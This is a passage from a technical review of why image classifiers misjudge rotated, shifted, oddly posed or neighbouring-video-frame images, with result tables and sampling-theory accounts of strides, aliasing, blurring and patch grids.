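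The 31% figure understates how often a classifier would be right in ordinary use, because people don't search 775 versions of a photograph for one that the classifier gets wrong. The figure also depends on the range and grid that the experimenter chose. The 63% figure for random changes is closer to ordinary use but still pessimistic, since half of the random rotations exceed 15 degrees and most photographers hold a camera straighter than that. Fawzi and Frossard later moved to a probabilistic measure of robustness in *Measuring the Effect of Nuisance Variables* (2016).

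The worst case matters if someone wants to fool the system. An attacker can run the worst-of-ten test without knowing the network's inner workings, using only its predictions on ten altered versions of a picture. The test makes the ImageNet network misclassify more than a third of the pictures it would otherwise get right.

The search makes the resulting errors weaker evidence that classifiers perceive images differently from people. It often finds images for which the classifier scored two labels almost equally, because at least one of the 775 alterations is likely to change its answer. The search also weakens the claim that nobody designed the picture to fool the classifier, because the experimenter picked the alteration for the error it caused.

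A 30-degree tilt, unlike a one-pixel shift, is also a change that people can plainly see. They would presumably still recognise most of the objects, though Engstrom and colleagues did not test this. Practice could explain why people would do better than the classifier, since they often see things at an angle and ImageNet photographs are mostly upright.

### Training and voting

If classifiers failed mainly because they had seen too few rotated and shifted pictures in training, adding such pictures should largely remove the problem. Engstrom and colleagues first applied a random rotation and shift to each training picture. Worst-case accuracy rose from 26% to 96% on MNIST and from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10, but barely changed on ImageNet.

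They then tried a more demanding kind of practice. For each training picture, they drew ten random alterations and trained the network on the one it handled worst, which made training about six times slower. They also tested voting, in which the network labels several slightly altered copies of a picture and gives the most common answer. These are the results for ImageNet:

| Training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 775 | Worst of 775, with voting |
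|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| Worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

Worst-of-ten training nearly eliminated the accuracy loss from random changes without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures. In the worst case, about 20 points of the original 45-point loss remained even with voting. Training therefore has a large effect, and any explanation of these errors must include it, but these methods did not produce an invariant network.

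Kanbak and colleagues also found that training on hard cases improves robustness more than training on random ones. After one extra round of training on CIFAR-10, their robustness score for a ResNet-18 rose from 1.13 to 1.55 with random alterations, and to 1.78 with the smallest alterations that had fooled the network. Training on these smallest alterations also made the network more robust to random changes, but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points.

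In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml added a penalty during training whenever the network's outputs for a picture and its altered version differed. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed about a fifth of the worst-case errors that remained with earlier training methods. It also outperformed networks designed specifically to handle rotation. Yang and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, robustness to rotations and shifts need not reduce ordinary accuracy, as long as the correct label stays the same when the picture is rotated or shifted. Other researchers have constructed cases in which robustness to pixel attacks does reduce ordinary accuracy.

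Engstrom and colleagues found that training a network against pixel attacks did not protect it against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, a network trained this way had a worst-case accuracy of 1.2%, far below the ordinary network's 26.0%. On CIFAR-10 it did slightly better than the ordinary network, at 6.0% against 2.8%, but it was less accurate on unaltered pictures. The researchers did not run this test on ImageNet. When they combined the two kinds of attack, the drops in accuracy roughly added up. This suggests that the two weaknesses are largely separate, and that an explanation of pixel attacks will not automatically cover rotations.

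### Familiar objects in strange poses

Rotating a photograph only turns it within its own plane, so rotation cannot show a bus from below. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used computer graphics to show objects from such angles. They bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and other things found on streets, and rendered them on a plain grey background. The network Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83% of the pictures rendered from ordinary viewpoints, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs.

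They then placed each object at random positions and distances and rotated it randomly around all three axes. Inception-v3 classified only 3.09% of poses correctly for the median object, which is the basis for the paper's claim that networks misclassify 97% of poses. Finding errors required no optimisation, because nearly every random pose caused one.

This figure does not estimate the error rate for street scenes, where buses are rarely upside down. It also combines several difficulties. The objects could be far from the virtual camera and so very small in the picture, and the correct answers came mostly from poses close to it. Small size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the network did far better with ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side. Some views may not contain enough information for anyone to name the object, and Alcorn and colleagues call naming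 an object from an arbitrary pose ill-posed. They did not measure in how many of the random poses people could name the object. The network's median confidence was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right.

In a second test, Alcorn and colleagues started from random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and changed one setting at a time. They tried 100 random values for each setting and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. The median was between 8 and 10 degrees for the three axes of rotation. A sideways movement of two pixels was enough to cause an error. Some of the starting poses were already unusual, so one should not expect such small changes to cause errors for a bus in a normal photograph.

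#### Transfer between networks

Alcorn and colleagues also tested AlexNet and ResNet-50 on the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. AlexNet's result is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because it also mislabelled 99.7% of random poses. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 10% of cases, and ResNet-50 in 28%.

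The result for YOLOv3 is more informative because it includes a baseline. YOLOv3, which locates objects as well as naming them, correctly identified the object in 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence, but in only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had got wrong. Poses that are hard for one network therefore tend to be hard for another, even though YOLOv3 had learned from a different collection of photographs.

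Training AlexNet on strange poses cut its error rate on such poses from 99.7% to 6.7% for objects in the training set, but the rate was still 89.2% for seven other objects from the same categories. The network may have memorised individual objects because the training set contained so few, and a much larger set might have given a better result.

#### The check against real photographs

To check whether networks fail on rendered pictures because they look artificial, Alcorn and colleagues matched 56 rendered pictures to real photographs with the same background and nearly the same pose. Inception-v3 gave both pictures in a pair the same label 71% of the time. They also collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, and rendered their own objects in the same poses. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, the network also mislabelled the rendered version 98.3%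 of the time.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network mislabels about 97% of random poses anyway. The photographs are better evidence, because they show that real objects in odd poses, such as an overturned school bus, also cause errors. Alcorn and colleagues also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles, and found errors there too. But the researchers selected these pictures for their errors, so the pictures can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

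### Newer networks

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) describes a grid search on vision transformers over 9 × 9 × 31 = 2,511 combinations of shift and rotation. Transformers with 16 × 16 pixel patches were about as vulnerable as comparable convolutional networks, and those with 32 × 32 pixel patches were more vulnerable.

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested every pose they rendered instead of searching for ones that cause errors. They rotated 17 objects around one axis at a time, in steps of two degrees, and tested 38 networks on all the images. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower than on upright objects, with an average drop of 29.5. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a very large network trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop.

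These losses are much smaller than the near-total failure Alcorn and colleagues reported, partly because the objects stayed at a fixed distance and turned around only one axis. When Abbas and Deny turned them around all three axes and also varied their size, the losses grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, accuracy was then close to the product of the accuracy under rotation alone and the accuracy under resizing alone. Each kind of change seems to add its own errors, so a network that is fairly accurate under each may still fail when several occur together.

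Training on rotated pictures helped EfficientNet-L2 handle them very well, but it still made errors when the object turned in depth. A simple program can rotate a photograph, but it can't turn the object in depth because a single photograph doesn't show hidden parts such as the underside of a chair.

The problem was much milder in footage of real objects. Abbas and Deny used a collection filmed by people walking around everyday objects. Accuracy averaged 5.2 percentage points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on both. Someone walking around a bench doesn't usually see it from underneath, so the rendered tests contain many views that are rare in everyday life.

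*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) asked networks and people to choose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. Five leading image classifiers were right 99.6% of the time for upright objects and 67.1% for rotated ones. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on the rotated objects.

The choice of pictures lowered the networks' score. Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because EfficientNet-L2 had misclassified them, and they used its wrong answer as the alternative label. The five classifiers scored 54.2% on those pictures, barely above guessing, and 80.0% on rotated pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had labelled correctly. The gap between people and the networks remains, but is much smaller, without the deliberately hard pictures.

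Vision-language models from 2024 varied widely on the same rotated pictures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%, GPT-4o 84.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%, which is close to the human score. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost only 4.7 points on the pictures that had fooled EfficientNet-L2. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also coped with the rotated photographs in Qiu and colleagues' more lenient test. Failure on strange poses is therefore common among neural networks but not inherent in them. A high score is not enough to establish whether a model reaches its answer the way a person does.

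## Errors between neighbouring frames of ordinary video

Ordinary video contains small, natural changes in position, size and pose. A few seconds of a dog walking past a camera include many pairs of unaltered frames that look the same to a viewer. Experimenters who shift or rotate a photograph instead have to choose which changes to test, and may add black corners or wrapped edges. Video also includes changes that are hard to simulate from a single photograph, such as an animal bending a leg.

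Azulay and Weiss show film of an otter that barely changes posture between frames, yet InceptionResNetV2's score for the correct label falls sharply. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a swimming alligator whose predicted label changes from frame to frame between unrelated categories. Classifiers labelled the alligator a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in other pictures. Both teams present these sequences as illustrations, so the sequences do not show how often such changes occur.

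Engineers call the problem flicker. A program that analyses stored film can reduce it by averaging over neighbouring frames, but a self-driving car would have to wait for the later ones to arrive. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2021) write in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* that flickering labels have reportedly led to fatal collisions, citing a US accident investigation.

### The chance of an error in one nearby frame

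Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, made the first large measurement. They used a public collection of 380,000 YouTube clips, each 15 to 20 seconds long, and drew 56,209 frames from different shots. Around each of these anchor frames they took the five frames before and the five after, at 15 frames per second, so the furthest was a third of a second away. Their measure is a conditional probability:

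robustness = P(f(neighbour) = y | f(anchor) = y)

Here f is the classifier and y is the correct label. The measure is the share of neighbouring frames that the classifier labels correctly, counting only those whose anchor frame it also labels correctly.

Gu and colleagues trained 12 architectures on anchor frames, once from scratch and once after pretraining on ImageNet. The 24 networks labelled between 72.5% and 88.7% of the test anchors correctly. Training on anchor frames removed a large confounding factor, because networks trained only on ImageNet lost an average of 27% in accuracy on the same video.

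Errors became more common as the frames got further apart in time, and the more accurate networks were more consistent between frames. The losses in accuracy were small, at about 3% for the best classifiers on frames up to 0.3 seconds away, according to Shankar and colleagues.

Across the 24 networks, robustness to changes between neighbouring frames had a correlation of 0.97 with robustness to small applied shifts. Both kinds of error may have the same cause, but both kinds of robustness also rose with accuracy, which could by itself produce much of the correlation.

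Gu and colleagues also checked whether the frames that caused errors were pixel attacks that had arisen by chance. Researchers usually limit such attacks by the largest change to any pixel value, often to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Between frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change averaged 213. Fewer than 0.01% of the pairs that caused an error fell within the limit of 16, compared with 1.6% of all pairs. The largest pixel change is a poor guide to how different two frames look, since one pixel can go from dark to bright when an edge moves past it. Still, almost all of these errors lie outside the range that pixel-attack research covers.

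None of several training methods, including one designed to resist pixel attacks, made all 12 architectures steadier. The largest gains for individual architectures were about one percentage point.

### The worst of about twenty frames

Nobody checked Gu and colleagues' frames by eye, so some of the errors may have followed a real change, such as a hand passing in front of the object. To address this, Shankar and colleagues had people review every frame they used. They took a random anchor frame from each video in two collections, ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB (which Gu and colleagues also used), and up to ten frames on either side.

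Four trained reviewers then compared 71,660 pairs, each an anchor and one nearby frame. They rejected a pair if the label was wrong, if there was significant motion or a significant change in background or blur, or if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. The reviewers saw one pair at a time, because people who watch a whole sequence can miss large changes. They discussed doubtful pairs together and kept a pair only if a strict majority agreed that the frames were similar. They kept about 81% of the pairs, which left 3,139 anchors with a median of 20 similar frames each.

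The scoring rule is much harsher than Gu and colleagues' measure:

acc(k) = 1 − (1/N) × Σ over anchors of max over b of L(f(b), y)

N is the number of anchors, and b ranges over the similar frames within k frames of the anchor. L is 1 if the classifier gets the frame wrong and 0 if it gets it right. A single error makes the whole set of frames count as wrong. The score uses the most damaging of these unaltered frames, much as Engstrom and colleagues searched for the most damaging rotation.

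These are the results for k = 10, about 0.3 seconds in each direction:

| Network and training | ImageNet-Vid, anchor | ImageNet-Vid, worst frame | Youtube-BB, anchor | Youtube-BB, worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 67.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, then video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152, then video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 92.9% | 84.7% |
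| CLIP | 95.3% | 89.2% | 95.2% | 88.5% |

The paper's abstract gives median losses of 16 and 10 percentage points for the two collections. The second figure looks too low, because the median losses in the full list of results that Shankar and colleagues (2019) published with the preprint are about 17 and 15 points.

The losses came from many categories rather than a few difficult ones. For the ResNet-152 on ImageNet-Vid, the median loss per category was 14.0 points, close to the overall loss, although lions and monkeys were particularly hard.

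Object detectors, which locate objects as well as label them, also did worse. They are usually scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector finds every object, draws its box accurately and labels it correctly. On the worst nearby frames, the scores of three detectors fell by 12.5 to 15.7 points. The scores still fell by 10.6 to 12.4 points when Shankar and colleagues ignored the labels and scored only the boxes, so flicker affects how well detectors locate objects as well as how they label them.

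### What training on video leaves

Training on video should help if the networks failed because video looks different from ImageNet photographs. It greatly improved accuracy, but on ImageNet-Vid the ResNet-50's drop in accuracy from anchor to worst frame barely changed, going from 15.0 points to 15.1. On Youtube-BB the drop shrank from 13.2 points to 9.4.

Measuring the loss in percentage points understates the improvement, because a more accurate network has more correct answers to lose. As a share of the anchors the network got right, the loss fell from 22% to 19% on ImageNet-Vid and from 23% to 10% on Youtube-BB. The small gain on ImageNet-Vid is still surprising, because Shankar and colleagues trained the network on every frame of that dataset's training videos, which contain long runs of nearly identical pictures with the same label.

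They also trained a network on the worst frame of each neighbourhood. The drop in accuracy between the anchors and their worst neighbouring frames shrank to 6.4 points, but accuracy on the anchors fell to only 36.2%. The network still failed on the worst frame for about 18% of the anchors it classified correctly, almost the same share as with ordinary video training, so the smaller drop mostly reflects lower accuracy on the anchors.

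CLIP did much better. It is a network from OpenAI that learned to match pictures with text from 400 million pairs collected online, and it lost only 6 to 7 points without any training on these videos. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already applied the worst-frame rule to a testbed of 204 ImageNet networks. To separate steadiness from accuracy, they used this measure:

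effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the anchors, acc₂ is accuracy on the worst frames, and β gives the worst-frame accuracy of an ordinary network with the same acc₁. Most training methods meant to improve robustness scored close to zero. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on far more data, scored 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid and 7.4 on Youtube-BB.

Networks trained against pixel attacks averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points. They were steadier than ordinary networks of the same accuracy, but their accuracy was low. On ImageNet-Vid, the ResNet-50s trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. Their steadiness still suggests that pixel attacks and flicker share some cause, although the changes between frames are far larger than those in an attack.

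### Models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the worst-frame test on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, a 2024 pilot study, reused both collections to compare CLIP with older networks, but it averaged the anchor and worst-frame accuracies, which hides the drop from the first to the second.

The closest recent measurement comes from drone video. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (Jamwal, 2026) tested SegEarth-OV, a model that assigns every pixel to a category such as road or building. Between consecutive sampled frames, 30.25% of the pixels changed category. The figure was still 26.24% after Jamwal matched the points that showed the same place, so most of the change was not simply due to camera movement. But no one checked whether the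 frames looked alike, and labelling every pixel, including those along the borders between objects, is harder than naming one object.

In *Before It Fades* (2026), researchers sampled frames from each video at slightly shifted positions and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on questions about the videos. Its accuracy stayed between 73.4% and 73.5%. Individual answers may still have changed, because newly correct answers would offset newly wrong ones.

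Engineers still design systems to compensate for these errors. *Albireo* (2026), a framework for detecting objects in video on small devices, keeps a recently recognised object in the output for up to two consecutive frames in which the detector misses it.

### Blur, compression and hidden objects

*Albireo* attributes flicker to partial occlusion, changes of lighting or scale, and motion blur. If these caused all the errors in Shankar and colleagues' test, the misclassified frames would simply be harder to recognise, and we could learn little from the errors about how networks recognise images.

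Judging by the human review, large changes, including objects moving out of sight, explain only a small part of the loss. Before the review, the ResNet-152 trained on video lost 16.2 points on ImageNet-Vid and 10.0 on Youtube-BB. After the reviewers removed the dissimilar and mislabelled frames, it lost 14.6 and 8.2. Milder changes probably explain more, because the reviewers removed frames for blur only when it had changed significantly, and frames further from the anchor still caused more errors after the review.

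Compression could also damage some frames. Video files store some frames in full, some as differences from earlier frames, and some as differences from both earlier and later frames. Shankar and colleagues removed each type in turn and measured ResNet-152's drop in accuracy again. It was 14.4 points without the first type, 10.2 without the second and 12.2 without the third. They conclude that compression is not a major cause. The two lower figures leave some room for doubt, but removing frames leaves fewer chances to find a misclassified one, and the 10.2 figure comes from only 415 of the 1,109 anchors.

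Networks trained on pictures with added noise, blur or compression damage lost about as much accuracy as the others, which also suggests that blur and compression are not the main causes. This evidence is indirect, since training on artificial blur may not prepare a network for the blur in real video.

### The worst frame for an imperfect observer

Anyone who makes occasional mistakes will score worse when one mistake in 21 frames counts as a failure. A person who mislabels 1% of frames through independent, momentary lapses would get all 21 right about 81% of the time (0.99²¹). Their accuracy would fall 18 points from 99%, more than most of the networks' did, even though their vision is normal.

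The networks' errors must cluster in certain videos. If 3% of nearby frames caused an error and the errors fell at random, about 46% of the sets of 20 neighbours would contain at least one, but the actual share was roughly 6% to 23% for the networks in the table. This clustering also reconciles the two studies, since the same behaviour can produce both a low average error rate and a much larger worst-frame loss. Shankar and colleagues attribute most of the difference between their results and Gu and colleagues' to the stricter rule.

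Part of the drop in accuracy comes from searching for each network's own worst frame. In the preprint, Shankar and colleagues also tested all the networks on one fixed set of frames, choosing for each anchor the neighbour that the most networks got wrong. Accuracy fell less, but still substantially. Some frames are therefore hard for many networks, which would not happen if the errors were random.

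An ordinary classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same frame, so a changed answer must come from some difference between the frames, however slight. A person's accuracy can also drop because of lapses of attention. Flicker is therefore better evidence about how a network processes images than an equally large drop in a person's accuracy would be about human vision.

Neither team scored people by the worst-frame rule. Shankar and colleagues' reviewers confirmed that the label fitted each frame, but they already knew the label and had the anchor beside it. That is a different task from naming thousands of single frames without either kind of help. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on two sets of ImageNet photographs, but it did not use the video frames. On pairs that reviewers judged similar, people's answers would very likely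 change less often than a ResNet-50's. It is much less certain that people would do better than CLIP, which lost 6 to 7 points.

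## Sampling theory as an explanation of shift failures

A layer with a stride above one keeps only the values at fixed grid positions and discards the rest. Shifting the picture changes which values fall on those positions, so later layers can receive different information from a picture and its shifted copy. Sampling theory, which dates back to work on telegraphs in the 1920s, gives the conditions under which this loss matters.

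*Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* illustrates the effect with a row of ten numbers in place of a picture: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0. A filter slides along the row and at each step adds the first and third of the three numbers it covers. The table gives the filter's outputs as the row moves to the right.

| Row moved by | All outputs | Sum | Every second output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
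| 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0 | 6 | 0 1 1 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 | 6 | 0 0 2 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 | 6 | 0 0 1 1 | 2 |

At a stride of one, the outputs move with the row and their sum stays the same. Edges aside, if r(x) is the response at position x, moving the picture by δ turns it into r(x − δ), and both versions contain the same numbers in different places:

Σ_x r(x − δ) = Σ_x r(x)

A network of any depth that ends in such a sum is fully invariant in Azulay and Weiss's sense, as long as none of its layers skips positions.

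At a stride of two, the sum alternates between 2 and 4. Azulay and Weiss describe the same problem for a unit that detects part of an object, such as an eye. Suppose the unit responds only when the eye is exactly at the centre of its patch. A stride of two then keeps the response when the eye is at an even position and discards it when the eye is at an odd one. A one-pixel shift may therefore cause the network to discard its only response to the eye.

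Engineers accept this because strides greatly reduce computation. A layer's computation grows with the square of its feature map's width, so halving the width cuts the computation to a quarter.

### The Nyquist condition and shiftable responses

Some strided layers lose nothing important. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of a steadily rising row, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small window. With a window width and stride of two, it turns the row into 1, 3, 5, 7. After a one-step shift, the result is 2, 4, 6. The two lists differ, but averaging neighbouring values in the first gives the second.

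The Nyquist condition for such a reconstruction is that the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. In an image, frequency means how often the brightness rises and falls over a given distance. Gradual shading has low frequencies, while sharp edges and fine texture have high ones. A layer with stride s takes one sample every s positions, so it can capture only patterns whose full cycle spans at least 2s positions.

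At a stride of two, that means four positions. The row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 repeats every two, which is too fast. The layer keeps either 1, 1, 1 or, after a one-step shift, 0, 0, 0, so fine stripes become a uniform bright or dark area. This distortion, called aliasing, occurs when a signal is sampled too coarsely to capture its fine detail. Zhang compares it to wheels that seem to turn backwards in films because the camera takes too few frames per second.

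Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, give the rule for where the fine detail ends up. If a pattern has n cycles across the map and the layer takes f samples across it, the pattern appears to have this many cycles:

Alias(n) = n mod f, if that is less than f/2

Alias(n) = (n mod f) − f, if it is more than f/2

With eight samples, a pattern of seven cycles appears as −1. It looks like a single slow cycle, and the minus sign means that it moves left when the picture moves right. Gruver and colleagues also proved how large an error this causes for a small shift in direction v. In one dimension, with H_n as the strength of each frequency, it is:

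error = (2πv)² Σ_n H_n² (Alias(n) − n)²

The error is zero if the map has no frequencies above the limit, because Alias(n) then equals n for everything in it.

Azulay and Weiss use the condition to prove that a network can have strides and still be invariant. They borrow the term "shiftable" from a 1992 paper by Simoncelli and colleagues. A response is shiftable if its value at any position can be interpolated from the positions that the stride keeps:

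r(x) = Σ_i B(x − x_i) r(x_i)

Here x_i are the kept positions, and B is a fixed curve that gives the weight of each kept value at a given distance. By the sampling theorem, a response is shiftable if and only if it meets the Nyquist condition. The proof takes three lines:

Σ_x r(x) = Σ_x Σ_i B(x − x_i) r(x_i)

= Σ_i r(x_i) Σ_x B(x − x_i)

= K Σ_i r(x_i)

The first line substitutes the definition, and the second swaps the order of the two sums. The inner sum then adds up one whole interpolation curve, which equals K wherever the curve is. The sum over the kept positions is therefore the full sum divided by K. A shift doesn't change the full sum, so it can't change the sum over the kept positions either.

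The individual values may still change. A detector with a broad response might give one strong output when the eye is at an even position and two weaker outputs with the same total when it is at an odd position.

Azulay and Weiss extend the result to pictures whose parts move separately, as when an animal turns its head but keeps its body still. The sum stays the same if everything a detector covers moves together. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) extends the result to shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which camera movement usually produces.

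### Max-pooling with and without a blur

Max-pooling can easily violate the condition, because taking the largest value preserves sharp jumps. Zhang gives the example of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. With a window of two and a stride of two, max-pooling gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row first shifts by one step, with the end wrapping around, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, which doubles the sum of the outputs from 2 to 4.

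Zhang split max-pooling into two operations. The first takes the larger value of every neighbouring pair, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This list moves with the input, so the failure comes from the second operation, which discards every other value. Depending on the shift, it keeps either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1.

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before sampling, and the split leaves a place to do it. Zhang replaces each value with a weighted average of itself (one half) and its two neighbours (one quarter each):

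| | Before sampling | Kept, original position | Kept, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without blur | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| With blur | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

Both blurred results add up to 3. The blur leaves half of each value where it was and moves the other half to the neighbouring positions, so the kept positions always receive half of the total. However, the two blurred lists still differ, and a later layer that treats strong and weak values differently may respond to the difference.

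### How a nonlinearity undoes the blur

Networks contain many such layers. The usual nonlinearity, called a ReLU, subtracts a threshold from each value and sets any negative result to zero. Azulay and Weiss show what it can do to a signal that a blur had made safe to sample:

| Step | Original | Moved by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
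| Keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 |
| ReLU with threshold 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 |

The sums agree after sampling but differ after the ReLU, which sets two medium values to zero but lets part of one large value through. Azulay and Weiss give the surviving value as 6, but a standard ReLU with a threshold of 5 gives 6 − 5 = 1. Their conclusion holds with either number.

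The problem remains when Azulay and Weiss repeat the example with an ideal filter, which removes every frequency above the limit. One version of the signal then has a single sample of 1, while the other has two samples of about 0.64, surrounded by smaller ones. Any threshold between 0.64 and 1 keeps the sample of 1 but removes the second signal entirely. Whether a blurred network is invariant therefore depends on the weights and thresholds it has learned.

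Michaeli and colleagues explain this in terms of frequencies. A ReLU has a sharp corner at its threshold that creates new frequencies with no upper limit, so no finite grid is fine enough to hold them all. A polynomial creates new frequencies only up to a limit. Squaring a signal, for instance, at most doubles its highest frequency. A network can therefore compute a polynomial on a finer grid, blur the result and return to the original grid without aliasing. Michaeli and colleagues used this method to build AFC, the network that Shifman and Weiss later tested, and proved that its guarantee against cyclic shifts extends to fractions of a pixel.

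The new frequencies can do harm even if no later layer has a stride. After one stride of two, a one-pixel movement of the picture is only half a step on the coarser grid. In the example above, the sum changes even though no further sampling follows the ReLU. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, call the new frequencies harmless until the next layer with a stride, and recommend blurring just before that layer. That is correct if a layer's input moves by whole steps.

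A network could in principle learn to blur its own feature maps, since a blur is a filter, but Vasconcelos and colleagues found places where it can't. Some shortcut connections in ResNets apply a filter one pixel wide, which is too narrow to average neighbouring values, and then skip positions. Earlier layers would have to remove the fine detail instead, and the network might need that detail to recognise the object.

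### Exact invariance at multiples of the stride

The theory also makes a precise prediction. If a shift is a multiple of the stride, the picture lines up with the grid again and the layer keeps the same values as before. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* shows this with a stride of four and the row 3, 2, 5, 2, 4, 1, 6, 3, 4, 6, 5, 5, which has zeros on either side:

| Shift | Values kept | Sum |
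|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5, 6, 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5, one place further along | 10 |

Strides multiply from layer to layer, so three layers with a stride of two have a total stride of eight. A network with total stride s guarantees exact invariance only when the shift is a multiple of s both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one shift in s². Azulay and Weiss put the total stride of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, so its guarantee covers only one in 3,600 shifts.

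Zhang confirmed the prediction inside a trained network. He took a VGG network with five stride-two max-pooling layers and gave it CIFAR-10 images shifted cyclically by every possible amount. At each layer, he compared the shifted image's feature map with the original's feature map shifted by the same amount. The two matched perfectly up to the first pooling layer. After it, they matched only for even shifts, and each further pooling layer doubled the spacing between perfect matches. Since the images are 32 pixels wide, only the unshifted image is guaranteed a match after five doublings.

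Accuracy shows the same pattern. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits with pooling windows of two, three or four pixels. Accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of the window size and dropped in between, even though the networks averaged their final maps over all positions.

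Azulay and Weiss tested whether sensitivity to shifts builds up through the layers of networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a separate classifier on the output of each of many intermediate layers and measured how often a one-pixel shift changed its label. The rate was below 5% for early layers and rose with depth, as expected if each stride adds to the sensitivity. Depth also adds nonlinearities, so the test doesn't separate their effect from that of the strides.

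### Patches as one large stride

A vision transformer first turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, called a token. *Alias-Free ViT* points out that this is mathematically the same as a convolution whose filter width and stride both equal the patch width. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the network's first step has a stride of 16.

*Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) proved the corresponding periodic rule. A row of pixels divided into patches of length L has L sets of tokens, one for each way of placing the grid. Shifting the row by L pixels gives the first set again, moved along by one token. In two dimensions, patches of 16 by 16 pixels allow 256 sets. Some transformers add further strides by merging neighbouring tokens or processing them in fixed windows.

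Even a shift by a whole patch may change a transformer's output. Many transformers add a code to each token for its position in the image, so the same tokens receive different codes when they move. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) identifies these codes as a second cause of failure.

Blurring is also less practical here, because a blur strong enough for a stride of 16 would remove most of the fine detail before the network could use it. *Alias-Free ViT* therefore replaces the single step with several small-stride convolutions and blurs a little before each one. It also changes how the tokens exchange information, because the standard method has a nonlinearity that breaks the guarantee for shifts smaller than a patch.

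To find where the error arises in trained networks, Gruver and colleagues calculated how quickly the output changes as a picture starts to move, and divided the total among the layers. In transformers, the patch step was the largest single source, and the other nonlinear layers contributed about equally to the rest. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from strides and nonlinearities.

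Recent models are still affected by how an image lines up with the patches they divide it into. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tested how well the image-processing parts of vision-language models preserve the cells of a grid drawn in a picture. Cells that lay within a patch tended to be easier to recover than cells split by a patch boundary, so a slightly denser grid could be much easier or harder to read depending on how it lined up with the patches.

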